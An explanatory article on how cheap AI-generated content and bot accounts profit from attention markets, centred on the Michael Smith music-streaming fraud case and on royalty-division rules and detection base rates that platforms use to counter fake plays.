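# Generated content and automated accounts in attention markets: how they profit and which defences work

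## What is an attention market, and why can it be flooded?

An attention market is a system that converts people's views, plays, clicks or votes into money, ranking or reputation. Most large websites and apps run at least one. A music service counts how often subscribers play a song and pays the song's owner a royalty. A video app may reward a clip with a higher ranking, showing it to many more people after the first few hundred viewers watch it to the end. A seller on an online marketplace builds a reputation from past buyers' star ratings, which persuades strangers to pay in advance. One reward often leads to another, since good ratings can move a seller's goods up the search results, which brings more sales and then more stars. Cheap generated content (text, images, audio or video produced mainly by an AI model) and automated accounts can be used to collect all of these rewards without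 earning them.

Economists tend to use the term more narrowly. *The Economics of Attention Markets* (Evans, 2017) describes platforms that acquire people's time with a mixture of content and ads, then sell marketers the chance to deliver messages during that time. Evans estimated that American adults would spend more than 500 billion hours with ad-supported content in 2019. A star rating or a vote can be worth faking even where nobody sells ads, so the wider definition is more useful for understanding fraud.

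Attention markets ration attention, which is scarce because information uses it up. The economist Herbert Simon made this argument in 1971, comparing information to rabbits that multiply until there is too little lettuce to feed them. He concluded that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and that people therefore need some way to allocate it (passage reproduced on the blog Conversable Economist, 2015). The working paper *The Economics of Attention* calls attention a "rivalrous" mental resource, meaning that a minute spent on one item is not available for any other.

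Simon also pointed out that most of the burden of information falls on whoever receives it, which matters more for fraud. Somebody who uploads a thousand songs pays to make them, but listeners and the platform have to sort through them.

### Flooding people and faking people

Public discussion often treats two different attacks as one. The first is a flood, a volume of items or accounts so large that it is profitable or harmful even though most of it is ignored. A flood of items still depends on real people watching the videos or clicking on the pages, even if only one person in a thousand does.

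The second attack does without the people. Its basic tool is the bot account, which is run by software but presented as a person's. Security researchers use the term Sybil attack when one party poses as many separate participants to gain more reward or influence than it is due. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced it to the literature as a term for forging multiple identities on a computer network, and proved how hard such forgery is to prevent without a central authority. A Sybil attack does not require bots, since a restaurant owner can carry one out by typing reviews of the restaurant under twelve names. Nor does running a single bot account count as a Sybil attack.

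Faking an audience works only because the platform rewards a count. A platform that pays per play cannot observe attention directly. It records only that an account played a song, and software can produce that record as easily as a listener can. A sender of junk email, by contrast, gains nothing from invented recipients, because they never buy anything.

Some schemes combine the two attacks, as when bot accounts play generated songs to collect royalties. The two are still worth distinguishing because a defence against one may not stop the other. Proof that every viewer is human does not help against ten thousand dull videos aimed at humans, and a perfect detector of generated music would not flag a song that a person wrote but only bots play.

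### When a flood pays

Let *c* be the cost of making and posting one item, *r* what the item earns if it succeeds, and *q* the probability that it succeeds. The average item then brings in *q* times *r*, and posting more of them pays as long as

*q* × *r* > *c*.

Suppose that one item in 1,000 earns $50 and the rest earn nothing, so the average item earns 5 cents. A producer whose items cost 2 cents each can post a million of them for $20,000, take in $50,000 and keep $30,000, even though 999,000 of the items earned nothing. If the same items cost $5 each, the producer spends $5 million to take in the same $50,000 from the same audience. Quality affects this calculation only through the chance that an item earns money, and that chance can be very small if each item costs little enough to make.

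Email spam depended on this arithmetic long before language models, and Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured it in *Spamalytics* (2008). They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to lead to harmless copies of the advertised shops. Over 26 days, almost 350 million pharmacy emails produced 28 attempted purchases worth $2,731.88 in total, or about $7.80 per million emails. Anecdotal reports put the price of hired spam delivery at a little under $80 per million, so a spammer who paid that price would have lost about 90% of the money spent. The pharmacy would probably also have kept about half of the revenue, so Kanich and colleagues estimated that hired delivery would make sense only if it were 20 times cheaper.

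Yet Storm went on sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues thought the likeliest explanation was that Storm's owners ran the campaign themselves. Distribution would then have cost roughly the pay of two or three good programmers, spread over a huge number of messages. They warned other researchers against applying their conversion rate to any other setting, and their sample of 28 is tiny. But profit clearly depends on *c*, even without a precise rate. Paper mail cost at least 25 cents a piece and could still be profitable because about one recipient in fifty responded.

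So far *q* has been a fixed number, and in a crowded market it is not. Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, treat the attention of people who receive junk mail and sales calls as a common property resource, like a fishery that any boat may enter. In their model *n* messages arrive and the receiver examines only *φ* of them, choosing blindly, so any one message has a chance of *φ*/*n*. Senders differ in the profit *π* that they make from an examined message. The most profitable enter first, and others follow until the last one just breaks even:

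(*φ*/*n*) × *π*(*n*) = *γ*,

where *γ* is the cost of sending. This is the earlier condition at its break-even point, with the crowding written in. A simplified case brings out what cheaper sending does. Give every sender the same profit *π* and hold the receiver's attention fixed, and the equation becomes *n* = *φπ*/*γ*. If the cost of a message falls to a tenth, ten times as many arrive. The receiver reads no more than before, and an honest sender's chance of a reading also falls to a tenth. No sender has a reason to take that loss into account, since it lands on the others.

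In the full model, the receiver also responds by reading less when the average message looks less worthwhile. Anderson and de Palma therefore find that a higher cost of sending can lead people to examine more messages.

This brake mostly doesn't apply to faked audiences. Bot accounts have no attention to exhaust, and adding a thousand fake plays does not by itself make the next thousand less likely to be counted. For such a scheme, *q* is mostly the chance of getting past the platform's checks, and *c* is the cost of setting up and running the accounts.

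A platform can change any term in the inequality. An upload fee raises *c*, a different payout rule can lower *r*, and a filter that removes items before they earn lowers *q*. In the worked example, a filter that removes 60% of the items cuts average takings from 5 cents to 2 and eliminates the profit, but the profit returns if items cost less than 2 cents. Producers may also respond by increasing volume. Kanich and colleagues note that email filters led spammers to send even more.

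### What generative AI changed

Email was always nearly free to send, but a listenable song or half an hour of talk used to take up somebody's working time, and platforms benefited from that without having to arrange it. *After One-Click Video* (2026) says the difficulty of production did the first round of selection for video platforms, because few people were both willing and able to make a video. The platform sorted the rest by showing new videos to some users and watching how they reacted. Each trial uses some of users' attention, which the platform cannot increase. In the paper's simulation of a free platform over one year, the trials worked at the past level of production but could no longer pick out good content once output passed three to five times that level. The simulation varies only one parameter, so it cannot locate the threshold for any real service, but it shows how a flood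 can do harm without deceiving anyone, by using up the views needed to identify the good videos.

In 2025 Inception Point AI, a podcast company with eight employees, was producing 3,000 episodes a week at $1 each, and an episode needed only 20 listeners to turn a profit, according to TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week*. The cost and the break-even audience imply advertising income of about 5 cents per listener. At that cost a company can afford to make shows about local pollen levels, which could hardly earn enough to pay a human presenter. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) defends cheap content on similar grounds: the audience for most niche subjects is too small to justify the cost of human production, and content that costs almost nothing can find an audience without being especially rewarding. This seems right but incomplete, since the inequality does not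 distinguish a swindle from a modest service. A platform that tries to stop every flood will also stop some things that people wanted.

A low *c* does not guarantee a profit either. Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the company's network had shrunk to 300 active shows, which it was no longer trying to monetise. The company's chief executive, Jeanine Wright, conceded that some of the publicity had been a strategy to get attention, but denied that the catalogue was ever a stunt.

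Making each account behave differently also takes less effort than it used to. Douceur opens by quoting Judith Donath, a scholar of online identity, who wrote that people can have as many electronic personas as they have "time and energy to create". Time and energy used to be a real limit. If an operator ran a thousand accounts from one script, they all used the same phrases and kept the same hours, which gave them away. Storm had a crude remedy, in which software filled the gaps in a template from word lists so that no two emails matched. A language model can go much further and give each account its own history, opinions and writing style.

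The fall in the cost of creating a convincing crowd is harder to estimate than the fall in the cost of making a podcast, and cheap variety may be superficial. Inception Point had more than 120 host personalities with backstories and flaws, but TheWrap found that nearly all of them spoke in a similar, monotonous rhythm.

### Why base rates govern detection

Detection looks like the natural answer to both attacks. Its usefulness depends on the quality of the detector and, just as much, on the base rate, which is the share of all items or accounts that really are fake before anyone applies a test. Take a detector that catches 99% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine cases. (A wrongly flagged genuine case is a false positive.) Run it on 10,000 cases at a time:

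| What the detector examines | Fakes flagged | Genuine cases flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads, half of them generated | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| Accounts, 2% of them fake | 198 | 98 | 67% |
| Accounts, 0.1% of them fake | 10 | 100 | 9% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but when 2% of accounts are fake, one flag in three falls on a real person because real accounts far outnumber fake ones. For 99% of flags to be correct at that base rate, the detector would have to flag only about one genuine account in 5,000 while still catching 99% of the fakes. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate entails.

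Even in the first row, fifty genuine uploads in every 10,000 get a false flag, which adds up quickly on a large service. A correct flag there shows only that a model made the item. It doesn't show whether the item cheated anyone or whether real people played it.

A further difficulty is that the base rate, the share of accounts that are bots, is usually unknown. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) examines research that relied on Botometer, a tool that scores social media accounts by how much they resemble bots. One of the tool's scores assumes that about half of accounts are bots, and another assumes 15%. This assumption makes a large difference. Suppose an account behaves in a way that is ten times as common among bots as among people. The chance that it is a bot is 91% if half of all accounts are bots, 64% if 15% are, and 17% if 2% are.

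Researchers who expected many bots tended to set a low threshold for calling an account a bot, so they found many. The paper calls this circular reasoning because they needed to know the share of bots to classify the accounts, and then calculated that share from the classifications. A platform that estimates its fake accounts by counting the accounts its own detector flags has the same problem, unless it has an independent check, such as a random sample of accounts whose owners it has identified by other means.

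## How do fake listeners and generated songs take royalties from real artists?

Music streaming services generally pay from a pool, funded by a percentage of their revenue, rather than a set price per play. They usually divide the pool by share of total plays, which is called the pro-rata rule. When bot accounts play a song, its owner's share of the pool grows and everybody else's shrinks. Each song draws on two pools, one for the recording and one for the composition. Recording money reaches performers through record companies and distributors (firms that deliver independent musicians' songs to the services), while composition money goes through collecting organisations. Somebody who owns a generated song outright can collect from both pools.

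The best documented case is that of Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician who ran bot accounts from 2017 to 2024. Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He also agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. On October 6, 2026, Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

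The fullest account of the scheme is the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). In it, prosecutors allege that Smith took more than $10 million, and he boasted in a February 2024 email of $12 million since 2019. The charges are accusations, and Smith pleaded guilty to one of the three, but much of the indictment consists of his own emails, including one in which he calculated what the bots would earn.

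### What a fake listener earned

On October 20, 2017, Smith emailed himself a forecast. He had 1,040 bot accounts, and each could play about 636 songs a day, or one every two minutes and 16 seconds, for a total of 661,440 plays a day. At an average royalty of half a cent per play, he expected $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year.

The forecast comes to about $97 a month for each of the 1,040 accounts. The indictment gives no subscription price, but in 2017 the leading services charged Americans about $10 a month for an individual subscription and about $15 for a family plan with up to six members. Smith typically bought family plans. Each account in a full family plan cost about $2.50 a month and would have brought in almost 39 times that amount. Even at the individual price, an account would have brought in nearly ten times its cost.

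With a margin that wide, an account could make a profit without playing all night. At half a cent a play, a $2.50 place pays for itself after 500 plays a month, or about 17 a day, which is less than an hour of listening. Limiting every account to a believable amount of human listening would have cut Smith's income sharply, but each account would still have made money. To earn as much, he would have needed many more accounts, and the U.S. Department of Justice described signing them up as labour-intensive. Smith paid people in the United States and abroad to type in the details of invented family members.

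His forecast overestimated the royalty per play. In 2024 he boasted of earning $12 million from more than 4 billion plays, or about 0.3 cents each. That raises the break-even point for each place on a family plan to about 28 plays a day, which is still an ordinary amount of listening.

Smith paid his large subscription bill out of the royalties. Between about 2020 and 2023, he moved $1.3 million of them onto debit cards in the names of fictitious employees, to buy bot accounts and promote the scheme. That averages $27,000 a month, enough for nearly 11,000 family-plan places at $2.50 each. The estimate is rough, since some of the money may have gone elsewhere and prices rose, but it fits the prosecutors' statement that he had as many as 10,000 active accounts at certain points. CMU's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud* says that royalties can exceed subscription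 costs on many services, and that fraudsters can exploit this gap until they are caught.

### Why the bots needed so many songs

Smith's first obstacle was that he owned too few songs. If he spread 661,440 plays a day over 100 songs, each song would suddenly get more than 6,600 plays a day. He tried using a music publicist's catalogue, then selling fake plays to other musicians for a fee or a share of their royalties. The U.S. Department of Justice said that neither method brought in enough songs.

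In 2018 Smith began working with a music promoter and the chief executive of an AI music company. By October his bots were playing generated songs. Under a contract from February 2019, he would receive between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, with full ownership, in return for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue from the songs, whichever was greater. At the minimum payment, each song cost between 20 cents and $2. The files were named with random strings of letters and numbers, and Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artist names, including "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calm Baseball".

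Unlike the items in an ordinary flood of generated content, these songs did not need an audience. Smith used them to spread out the bots' plays and avoid detection. In May 2019 he told a partner, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down." A month later he asked for another 10,000 songs so that he could "spread this out more". Each additional song made the existing bots a little less likely to be detected.

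In the indictment, prosecutors somewhat exaggerated how thinly the plays were spread. They wrote that a billion plays across tens of thousands of songs would mean only a couple of plays for each, but the average would be at least 10,000. Smith's actual catalogue was larger. If it held 200,000 songs, 4 billion plays over five years would average 20,000 per song, or about 11 a day, which would be believable for an obscure musician with a few fans.

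The total was much less believable. In April 2023 his songs collected 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music, nearly nine times as many as Taylor Swift's entire catalogue, according to Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*. The comparison covers only family-plan accounts, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026), so it does not show that Smith overtook Swift on the service as a whole. Still, his total works out to about 2.7 million plays a day. Even if all 10,000 accounts were on YouTube Music, each must have averaged about 270 songs a day, or more than 13 hours of three-minute tracks.

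Spreading plays across thousands of songs hid the scheme only from checks that looked at one song at a time. Checks on accounts, or on the combined plays of everything one person owned, could still have detected it. To evade those, Smith used false names and internet connections that disguised the accounts' common origin, among other precautions.

Streaming fraud can also work without generated music. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* reports that a Danish court convicted a man in 2024 of using bots to inflate plays of just 689 tracks. Smith himself started with music made by people, and generated songs then let him expand the scheme.

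### Why the warnings did not stop the payments

Companies suspected Smith of streaming abuse early on. In March 2018 a distributor told him that one of his songs fitted the usual pattern. In October it wrote that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove his releases from all of them. Smith replied that there was "absolutely no fraud going on whatsoever" and asked how to appeal.

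Novaknown argues that the distributor's warning taught Smith how to avoid the next one, and cites an email from the same month in which he asked for "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". But the email may have come before the warning, since Smith sent it on October 4 and prosecutors date the warning only to "in or about October". An email from late December supports the argument better, since in it he wanted more songs to get around "the anti fraud policies these guys are all using now".

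At least one streaming service acted against Smith years before prosecutors charged him in September 2024. In March 2019 it concluded that he had committed fraud and informed another of his distributors. Smith then wrote to the service, demanding proof and complaining that it had withheld money he said it owed him. The U.S. Department of Justice said he wanted his music reinstated, so the service had evidently taken songs down and stopped some payments.

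The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which distributes one kind of American songwriting royalty, stopped paying Smith in March and April 2023. His representatives told it that his works were "human-authored" and offered to explain how he composed so quickly. After the guilty plea, the MLC said in a statement published by Music Business Worldwide that it had "identified the fraud early". The bots had been running for about six years when the MLC stopped the payments, though it had been paying royalties only since 2021.

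Other payments continued largely because no single organisation could stop them all. Smith's songs reached at least four services through at least three distributors. The MLC could withhold only the type of royalty it handled, while other organisations paid songwriters for public performance and the services paid for recordings through the distributors. On March 3, 2023, Smith assured a distributor in Florida that he would not engage in fraudulent streaming, and two weeks later his representative was arguing with the MLC.

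The services probably also had little incentive to stop fake plays. If a service owes rights holders a fixed percentage of its revenue, it pays out the same total whether or not some plays are fake, and each bot account is also a paying subscriber. The published record does not establish that any service ignored fake plays for this reason. Other musicians lost money directly, but they could not see the accounts.

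### Whether anybody was hurt

According to Novaknown, Smith's lawyers told the court that the losses were "a drop in an ocean" and that "no individual artist or songwriter suffered meaningful financial harm". They added that artificial streaming was common in the business, including among major labels.

The arithmetic supports their first point. The forfeited $8.09 million comes to about $1.16 million a year over seven years. If the pools Smith drew on held a combined $5 billion a year, he took about one dollar in 4,300, and a musician who should have received $20,000 lost less than $5. The real loss was smaller still, because some of the money he took came from his own subscriptions.

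This defence is weak because the same reasoning would excuse almost any theft from a large enough pool. Such small individual losses also made the fraud hard to stop, because no musician had a reason to look for a missing $5 or any means of finding it. Koeltl answered, "The victims are the artists." Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, reports that the judge called the fraud "extremely serious" and pointed to how long it had lasted.

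Prosecutors had asked for a sentence closer to four years. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, had told the court that people commit this kind of fraud partly because they see little legal risk in it. One conviction may not change that perception much. Cooke notes that it was the first in the United States, and it came nine years after the bots started. The Danish defendant also received 18 months at first, but an appeal court raised the sentence to 24 months after finding more extensive fraud.

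### How much generated music there is now

Smith needed a supplier to get 10,000 songs in a month. In June 2026 the French streaming service Deezer counted about 90,000 generated tracks arriving every day, and on peak days they made up more than half of all uploads. Yet they accounted for only 1–3% of listening, and Deezer judged up to 85% of the plays of generated tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent.

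These figures suggest that generated music has a very small real audience. If 85% of its plays were still fake in 2026, real listeners would account for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays on the service, and fake plays for between about 0.9% and 2.6%. That fake share is a small part of the pool, but far more than the one dollar in 4,300 in the Smith example.

These figures come from Deezer and depend on its judgements about whether a model made each track and whether a bot played it. An error in either judgement would change the 85%, which is a maximum because Deezer reports it as "up to" 85%. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the figures, because it has offered its detector to other companies under licence since January 2026. The figures may still be right, but the upload count looks more reliable than the fraud rate, because even a sizeable error in it would leave a huge number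 of tracks.

A high fraud rate among generated tracks also doesn't reveal what share of all streaming fraud involves them, since bots play human recordings too.

### Rules against fraud and rules against AI

Music services have responded with measures that address how a song was made, how it was uploaded, or who played it.

| Measure | What triggers it | Who may lose unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer removes plays it judges fraudulent from royalty calculations | Fake listening | Musicians whose songs somebody else's bots played |
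| Deezer keeps fully generated tracks out of recommendations | AI origin | Makers of generated music that some people would enjoy |
| Spotify deletes spam tracks, more than 75 million in the year to September 2025 | Spam, such as mass uploads and duplicates | Prolific musicians whose tracks are short or similar |
| Tidal bans generated tracks (November 2026) | AI origin | Makers and listeners of generated music |
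| YouTube excludes fully generated tracks from subscription payouts (December 2026) | AI origin | Makers of generated music with a real audience |

The measures based on AI origin can also harm musicians who used no AI, if a detector wrongly flags their recordings. At a service that receives 90,000 genuine tracks a day, a detector that misjudges one in a thousand would wrongly flag almost 33,000 a year. On Deezer, a wrongly flagged track would stay available but lose recommendations that might have brought it new listeners. A ban would remove the track altogether, so a service that bans AI music needs a more accurate detector, or at least a quick appeal process.

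YouTube's rule would have greatly reduced Smith's royalties, since all of the 80.9 million plays in April 2023 came from subscribers' accounts and the songs were generated. Without payment for generated songs, he would have had to return to a small catalogue, with too many plays per song to avoid detection. This is the best argument for treating AI origin as a fraud problem, because bots are easier to detect when they can't spread their plays across many cheap songs. But the rule works only if the service can recognise generated songs, and Smith had a strong incentive to disguise his. His supplier told him in 2020 that the songs were 10 to 20 times better than before and could now include vocals. The rule also wouldn't have stopped the bots he ran in 2017, which played music he had made himself.

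Rules based on origin also have to set a limit on how much of a song can be generated. A rule that covers only "fully generated" songs exempts one with a generated backing track and a human singer, which seems fair to the singer. But anyone can easily get around that rule by adding a few seconds of a real voice to each file.

Removing fake plays targets the fraud itself, whoever or whatever made the song, but it also hurts some innocent musicians. Smith lied when he told the streaming service in 2019 that any artificial plays must have come from promotion companies "who claim to be legitimate". The excuse was plausible, though, because a musician can hire a promoter in good faith and get bots. Refusing to pay for those plays takes away nothing the musician had earned, but deleting the song or closing the account punishes them for something the promoter did.

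If a service wants to protect the royalty pool, detecting fake plays is therefore a better approach than restricting generated songs. A generated lullaby that a thousand parents play every night takes money from other musicians only in the way any popular song does. Tidal and YouTube may have other reasons for their rules, such as a belief that subscription money should support people who make music. That aim is reasonable, but it is separate from stopping fraud, and a low fraud rate among generated songs would not settle whether a service should pursue it.

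## Can a royalty rule make fake listeners unprofitable?

A service has to recognise fake plays before it can remove them, and Smith's bots kept earning for years after the first warnings. A payout rule might prevent some fake plays without the service having to recognise them. If a bot account can never earn more than it costs to run, nobody has a reason to run one for the royalties.

### Two rules and one bot

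Suppose that *n* subscribers each pay the same monthly fee *F*, and that the service passes a fraction *b* of the money on to artists. Write *w*ᵢⱼ for the number of times subscriber *i* plays artist *j*, and *W*ᵢ for all of that subscriber's plays. The pro-rata rule pays artist *j*

(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σᵢ *W*ᵢ) × *bnF*,

which is the artist's share of all plays multiplied by the whole pool. (Σᵢ means "add up over all subscribers".) The main alternative is the user-centric rule, which divides each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played. It pays artist *j*

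Σᵢ (*w*ᵢⱼ ÷ *W*ᵢ) × *bF*.

A hypothetical platform has two artists, Ada and Bo, and three subscribers who pay $10 each, of which $7 goes to artists. In one month, the first subscriber plays Ada 400 times, the second plays each artist 50 times, and the third plays Bo 100 times. Bo then pays $10 for a bot account that plays his songs 1,400 times.

| Rule | Ada, before and after the bot | Bo, before and after the bot | Bo's profit on the bot |
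|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | $15.75, then $6.30 | $5.25, then $21.70 | $6.45 |
| User-centric | $10.50, then $10.50 | $10.50, then $17.50 | –$3.00 |

Under the pro-rata rule, Bo takes in an extra $16.45. Seven dollars of that comes from the fee he paid for the bot, and the other $9.45 would otherwise have gone to Ada. Under the user-centric rule, he gets back only the $7 from the bot's fee, however many plays the bot generates, so he loses the $3 that the service keeps.

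The rules also divide the money differently before the bot arrives. Ada's most devoted listener accounts for two thirds of all plays but only one third of the money. The pro-rata rule rewards Ada for having this listener because it pays by plays, and a bot exploits the same feature.

### Which rules resist manipulation

*Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into general tests. It assumes that every user pays the same fee and that the rule cannot tell real users or artists from fake ones.

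A rule is *fraud-proof* if adding *k* fake users can never raise the combined payments to any group of artists by more than *k* subscription fees. It is *bribery-proof* if the same limit holds when *k* existing users change what they play. Bribery covers streaming farms, where an artist pays real users' subscriptions in return for plays. Fans may also change what they play without being paid. The band Vulfpeck, for example, released an album of silent tracks and asked fans to stream it while they slept (Yu 2026, *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*).

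*Sybil-proofness* concerns fake artists. It requires that an artist who splits into several names receive the same total payment as before, provided each user plays those names exactly as much in total as they played the original artist.

The words "any group of artists" are important in these definitions. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023), in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, had already favoured the user-centric rule, but one of their axioms limits what a single artist can gain when one user's listening changes. That would be weak protection against someone who, like Smith, collects royalties under many artist names.

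| Rule | Fraud-proof | Bribery-proof | Sybil-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | No | No | Yes |
| User-centric | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal split of each fee among all artists the user played | Yes | Yes | No |
| ScaledUserProp (below) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the pro-rata rule, if 1,000 subscribers each play one artist once, a new account that plays another artist 1,000 times takes half the pool, or about $3,500 for a $10 fee. Under the user-centric rule, a new account can raise anyone's income by at most its own fee, and it takes nothing from anyone else. The equal split is not Sybil-proof, because an artist who shares a subscriber with one other artist can raise their share of that subscriber's fee from half to two thirds by splitting into two names.

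Pro-rata passes the Sybil test because splitting a catalogue across artist names doesn't change the number of plays. Smith's invented names therefore didn't increase the royalty on a given number of plays, and only made the plays harder to notice.

Ghosh and colleagues define an artist group's "potentially suspicious profit" as the most that any set of users could have added to the group's pro-rata income, minus those users' fees. An investigator would like to find a small group of artists with a large suspicious profit. Checking artists one at a time can miss a fraudster who spreads plays over several names, while a search with no limit on group size may pick out honest musicians with devoted fans. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a group of at most *k* artists reaches a given suspicious profit is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose proposed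 solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves all cases of such a problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Trying every group is impractical because 439,000 artists form nearly 10⁵⁰ different groups of ten.

The theorem, though, applies only to the hardest possible cases and to an investigator who sees only play counts. Real services can also check payment details and internet connections, and they can find fraud without a perfect search. Even a perfect search wouldn't prove fraud, because innocent heavy listening can also produce a high suspicious profit.

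### A compromise, and what it costs

The user-centric rule passes all three tests, but it pays very different amounts per play, which is a reason to look for another rule. On the toy platform, a play earns 70 cents if the listener plays ten songs a month and 0.7 cents if the listener plays a thousand. Ghosh and colleagues prove that some inequality of this kind is unavoidable, because any rule that puts a fixed limit on the ratio between the best-paid and worst-paid artists' income per play fails both fraud-proofness and bribery-proofness.

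The ScaledUserProp rule is designed to keep the inequality small. The service takes more of its commission from light listeners and less from heavy ones. Each subscriber contributes a fixed amount per play, up to their whole fee. The service sets that amount so that the contributions add up to the artists' usual share of revenue. Each subscriber's contribution goes only to the artists they played.

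On the toy platform, the heavy listener contributes the full $10 and the other two contribute $5.50 each. Ada gets $12.75 and Bo gets $8.25, amounts that fall between those under the other two rules. If Bo spends $10 to add his bot, his income rises by only $7.75, to $16, so he loses $2.25 and has no reason to do it. The bot would also take 75 cents from Ada, who would lose nothing under the user-centric rule.

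ScaledUserProp gives the same result as the pro-rata rule if no subscriber's plays exceed 1/*b* times the average, or 1.43 times the average with *b* = 0.7. It works rather like that rule, but limits the influence of unusually heavy accounts.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the rules on listening histories covering about 583,000 users, 439,000 artists and 27 billion plays, looking at income per play for the 100 best-paid and 100 worst-paid artists. Of the three fraud-proof rules, ScaledUserProp came closest to equal pay, except when the service passed on nearly all of its revenue, and the equal split did worst. ScaledUserProp lowered income per play for the top 100 quickly but raised it for the bottom 100 only gradually. They also ran 100 simulations, each with 10,000 users and 1,000 artists, in which every user played between 1 and 100 randomly chosen artists. The user-centric rule and the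 equal split gave almost identical results in these, probably because the simulated artists did not differ in whether they attracted heavy or light listeners.

These experiments measure only fairness, defined as equal pay per play. No bots were added to the data, so the argument that a royalty rule can make fraud unprofitable depends on the proofs, which assume that every account costs its operator a full fee.

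### The case for keeping pro-rata

Yu thinks the tests are too strict because they assume a bot can play without limit. A real service removes accounts that play day and night, so the important limit is how many plays each fake user can get past the checks.

The threshold is easy to derive for a large platform. Set the fee to 1, and let the average user make *a* plays a month. Each play is then worth *b*/*a*. A fake user with *u* undetected plays brings in *bu*/*a*, and costs *d*, which covers the fee and the price of running the account. For a musician with a negligible real audience, cheating pays only if *u*/*a* is greater than *d*/*b*. In other words, the fake user's undetected plays must exceed the average by more than the fraction

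(*d* – *b*)/*b*.

With *b* = 0.7 and *d* = 1.1, the fraction is 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, so to be profitable a fake user has to generate more than 1.57 times the average number of plays without being caught. Musicians with real audiences need a little more, since every fake play also lowers the value of their genuine ones. If a service can hold all bots below the threshold, not using bots is the best choice for every artist, whatever the others do.

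That condition is hard to meet. Deezer puts its average user at 600 plays a month, which makes the threshold about 940, or 31 songs a day, roughly an hour and a half of music. A service that removed everyone above that level would remove many real people, so it would have to tell bots from fairly ordinary listeners by something other than volume. Smith's forecast of 636 songs a day was more than 30 times Deezer's average.

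Family plans lower the threshold further. Yu assumes that a fake user costs more than one standard fee. But if the average listener brings in $5 a month and a place on a full family plan costs $2.50, a bot covers its subscription at 0.71 times the average amount of listening, so it could make a profit while listening less than most people do. The user-centric rule avoids this problem, provided the service divides what each account actually paid.

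When bots do get past the threshold, Yu shows that total fraud still has a ceiling. Every fake play makes all plays worth less, so artists stop buying bots once another would no longer pay for itself. Total plays can never exceed real plays by more than a factor of

(*u*/*a* – 1) ÷ ((*d* – *b*)/*b*).

The result is correct, but the bound can be large. If bots can pass at three times the average, the ceiling in the worked example is 2 ÷ 0.57, or 3.5, allowing up to 2.5 fake plays for every real one. A play would then be worth about half as much as before, and honest artists would have lost 48% of their income, most of it spent on fake users that produce nothing anybody wants.

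In Yu's model, the artists with the smallest real audiences cheat, because they have the least to lose from diluting the value of a play. On a large platform that anybody can join, only those with practically no listeners cheat. Yu adds that fraud may even make the distribution fairer, in the sense that the worst-off artist ends up with more. This seems the weakest part of the defence, because it treats somebody with no listeners and a bot farm as a poor musician, so a person like Smith would count as one of the worst-off artists whose gains make the distribution fairer.

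Yu's practical proposals are more persuasive. Identity checks raise *d*. A service can also pay part of its royalties pro-rata and the rest user-centrically, and the permitted excess rises as the pro-rata share falls. An even split would double the excess, moving the threshold from 1.57 to 2.14 times the average and making detection easier.

### Minimum-play thresholds

Since April 2024, Spotify has instead required a track to have 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months before it earns recording royalties. According to Hypebeast's *Spotify Has a New System for Paying Streaming Royalties* (2023), the company expected this to stop uploaders from collecting pennies on a huge number of tracks. In *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* (2024), Spotify also argues that the excluded tracks account for only 0.5% of plays and earn about two cents a month each,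 which often never reaches the artist because distributors and banks set minimum payments and charge fees.

Yu finds that such a threshold either fails to deter fraud or harms everybody. If it is low, cheats would pass it anyway, so nothing changes. If it is slightly above the play count they would otherwise have reached, they buy just enough extra plays to qualify. Those fake plays dilute everybody's income, and the cheats also pay for more bots, so all artists, including the cheats, end up worse off. Yu leaves out much higher thresholds, which might drive the cheats away but would also cut off musicians who depend on the money.

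The model treats each track as a separate artist, so it leaves out the effect Spotify intended. An operator with one set of bots and 10,000 songs can choose how to spread the plays, and a minimum forces the operator to concentrate them on fewer songs, where they might be easier to detect. But Spotify's minimum of 1,000 plays a year is fewer than three a day. Smith's songs would have averaged about 11 a day even across a catalogue of 200,000, so he would have met the minimum without changing anything. Yu's conclusion therefore holds in Smith's case, though for a simpler reason.

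A separate measure may do more to discourage fraudsters from spreading fake streams across many songs. According to Hypebot's *Spotify confirms royalty changes, predicts $1B more for (some) artists*, Spotify charges labels and distributors a fee, reportedly about $10, for each track with flagrant artificial streaming. Using more songs can therefore increase the total fee, but Spotify charges only for songs it catches.
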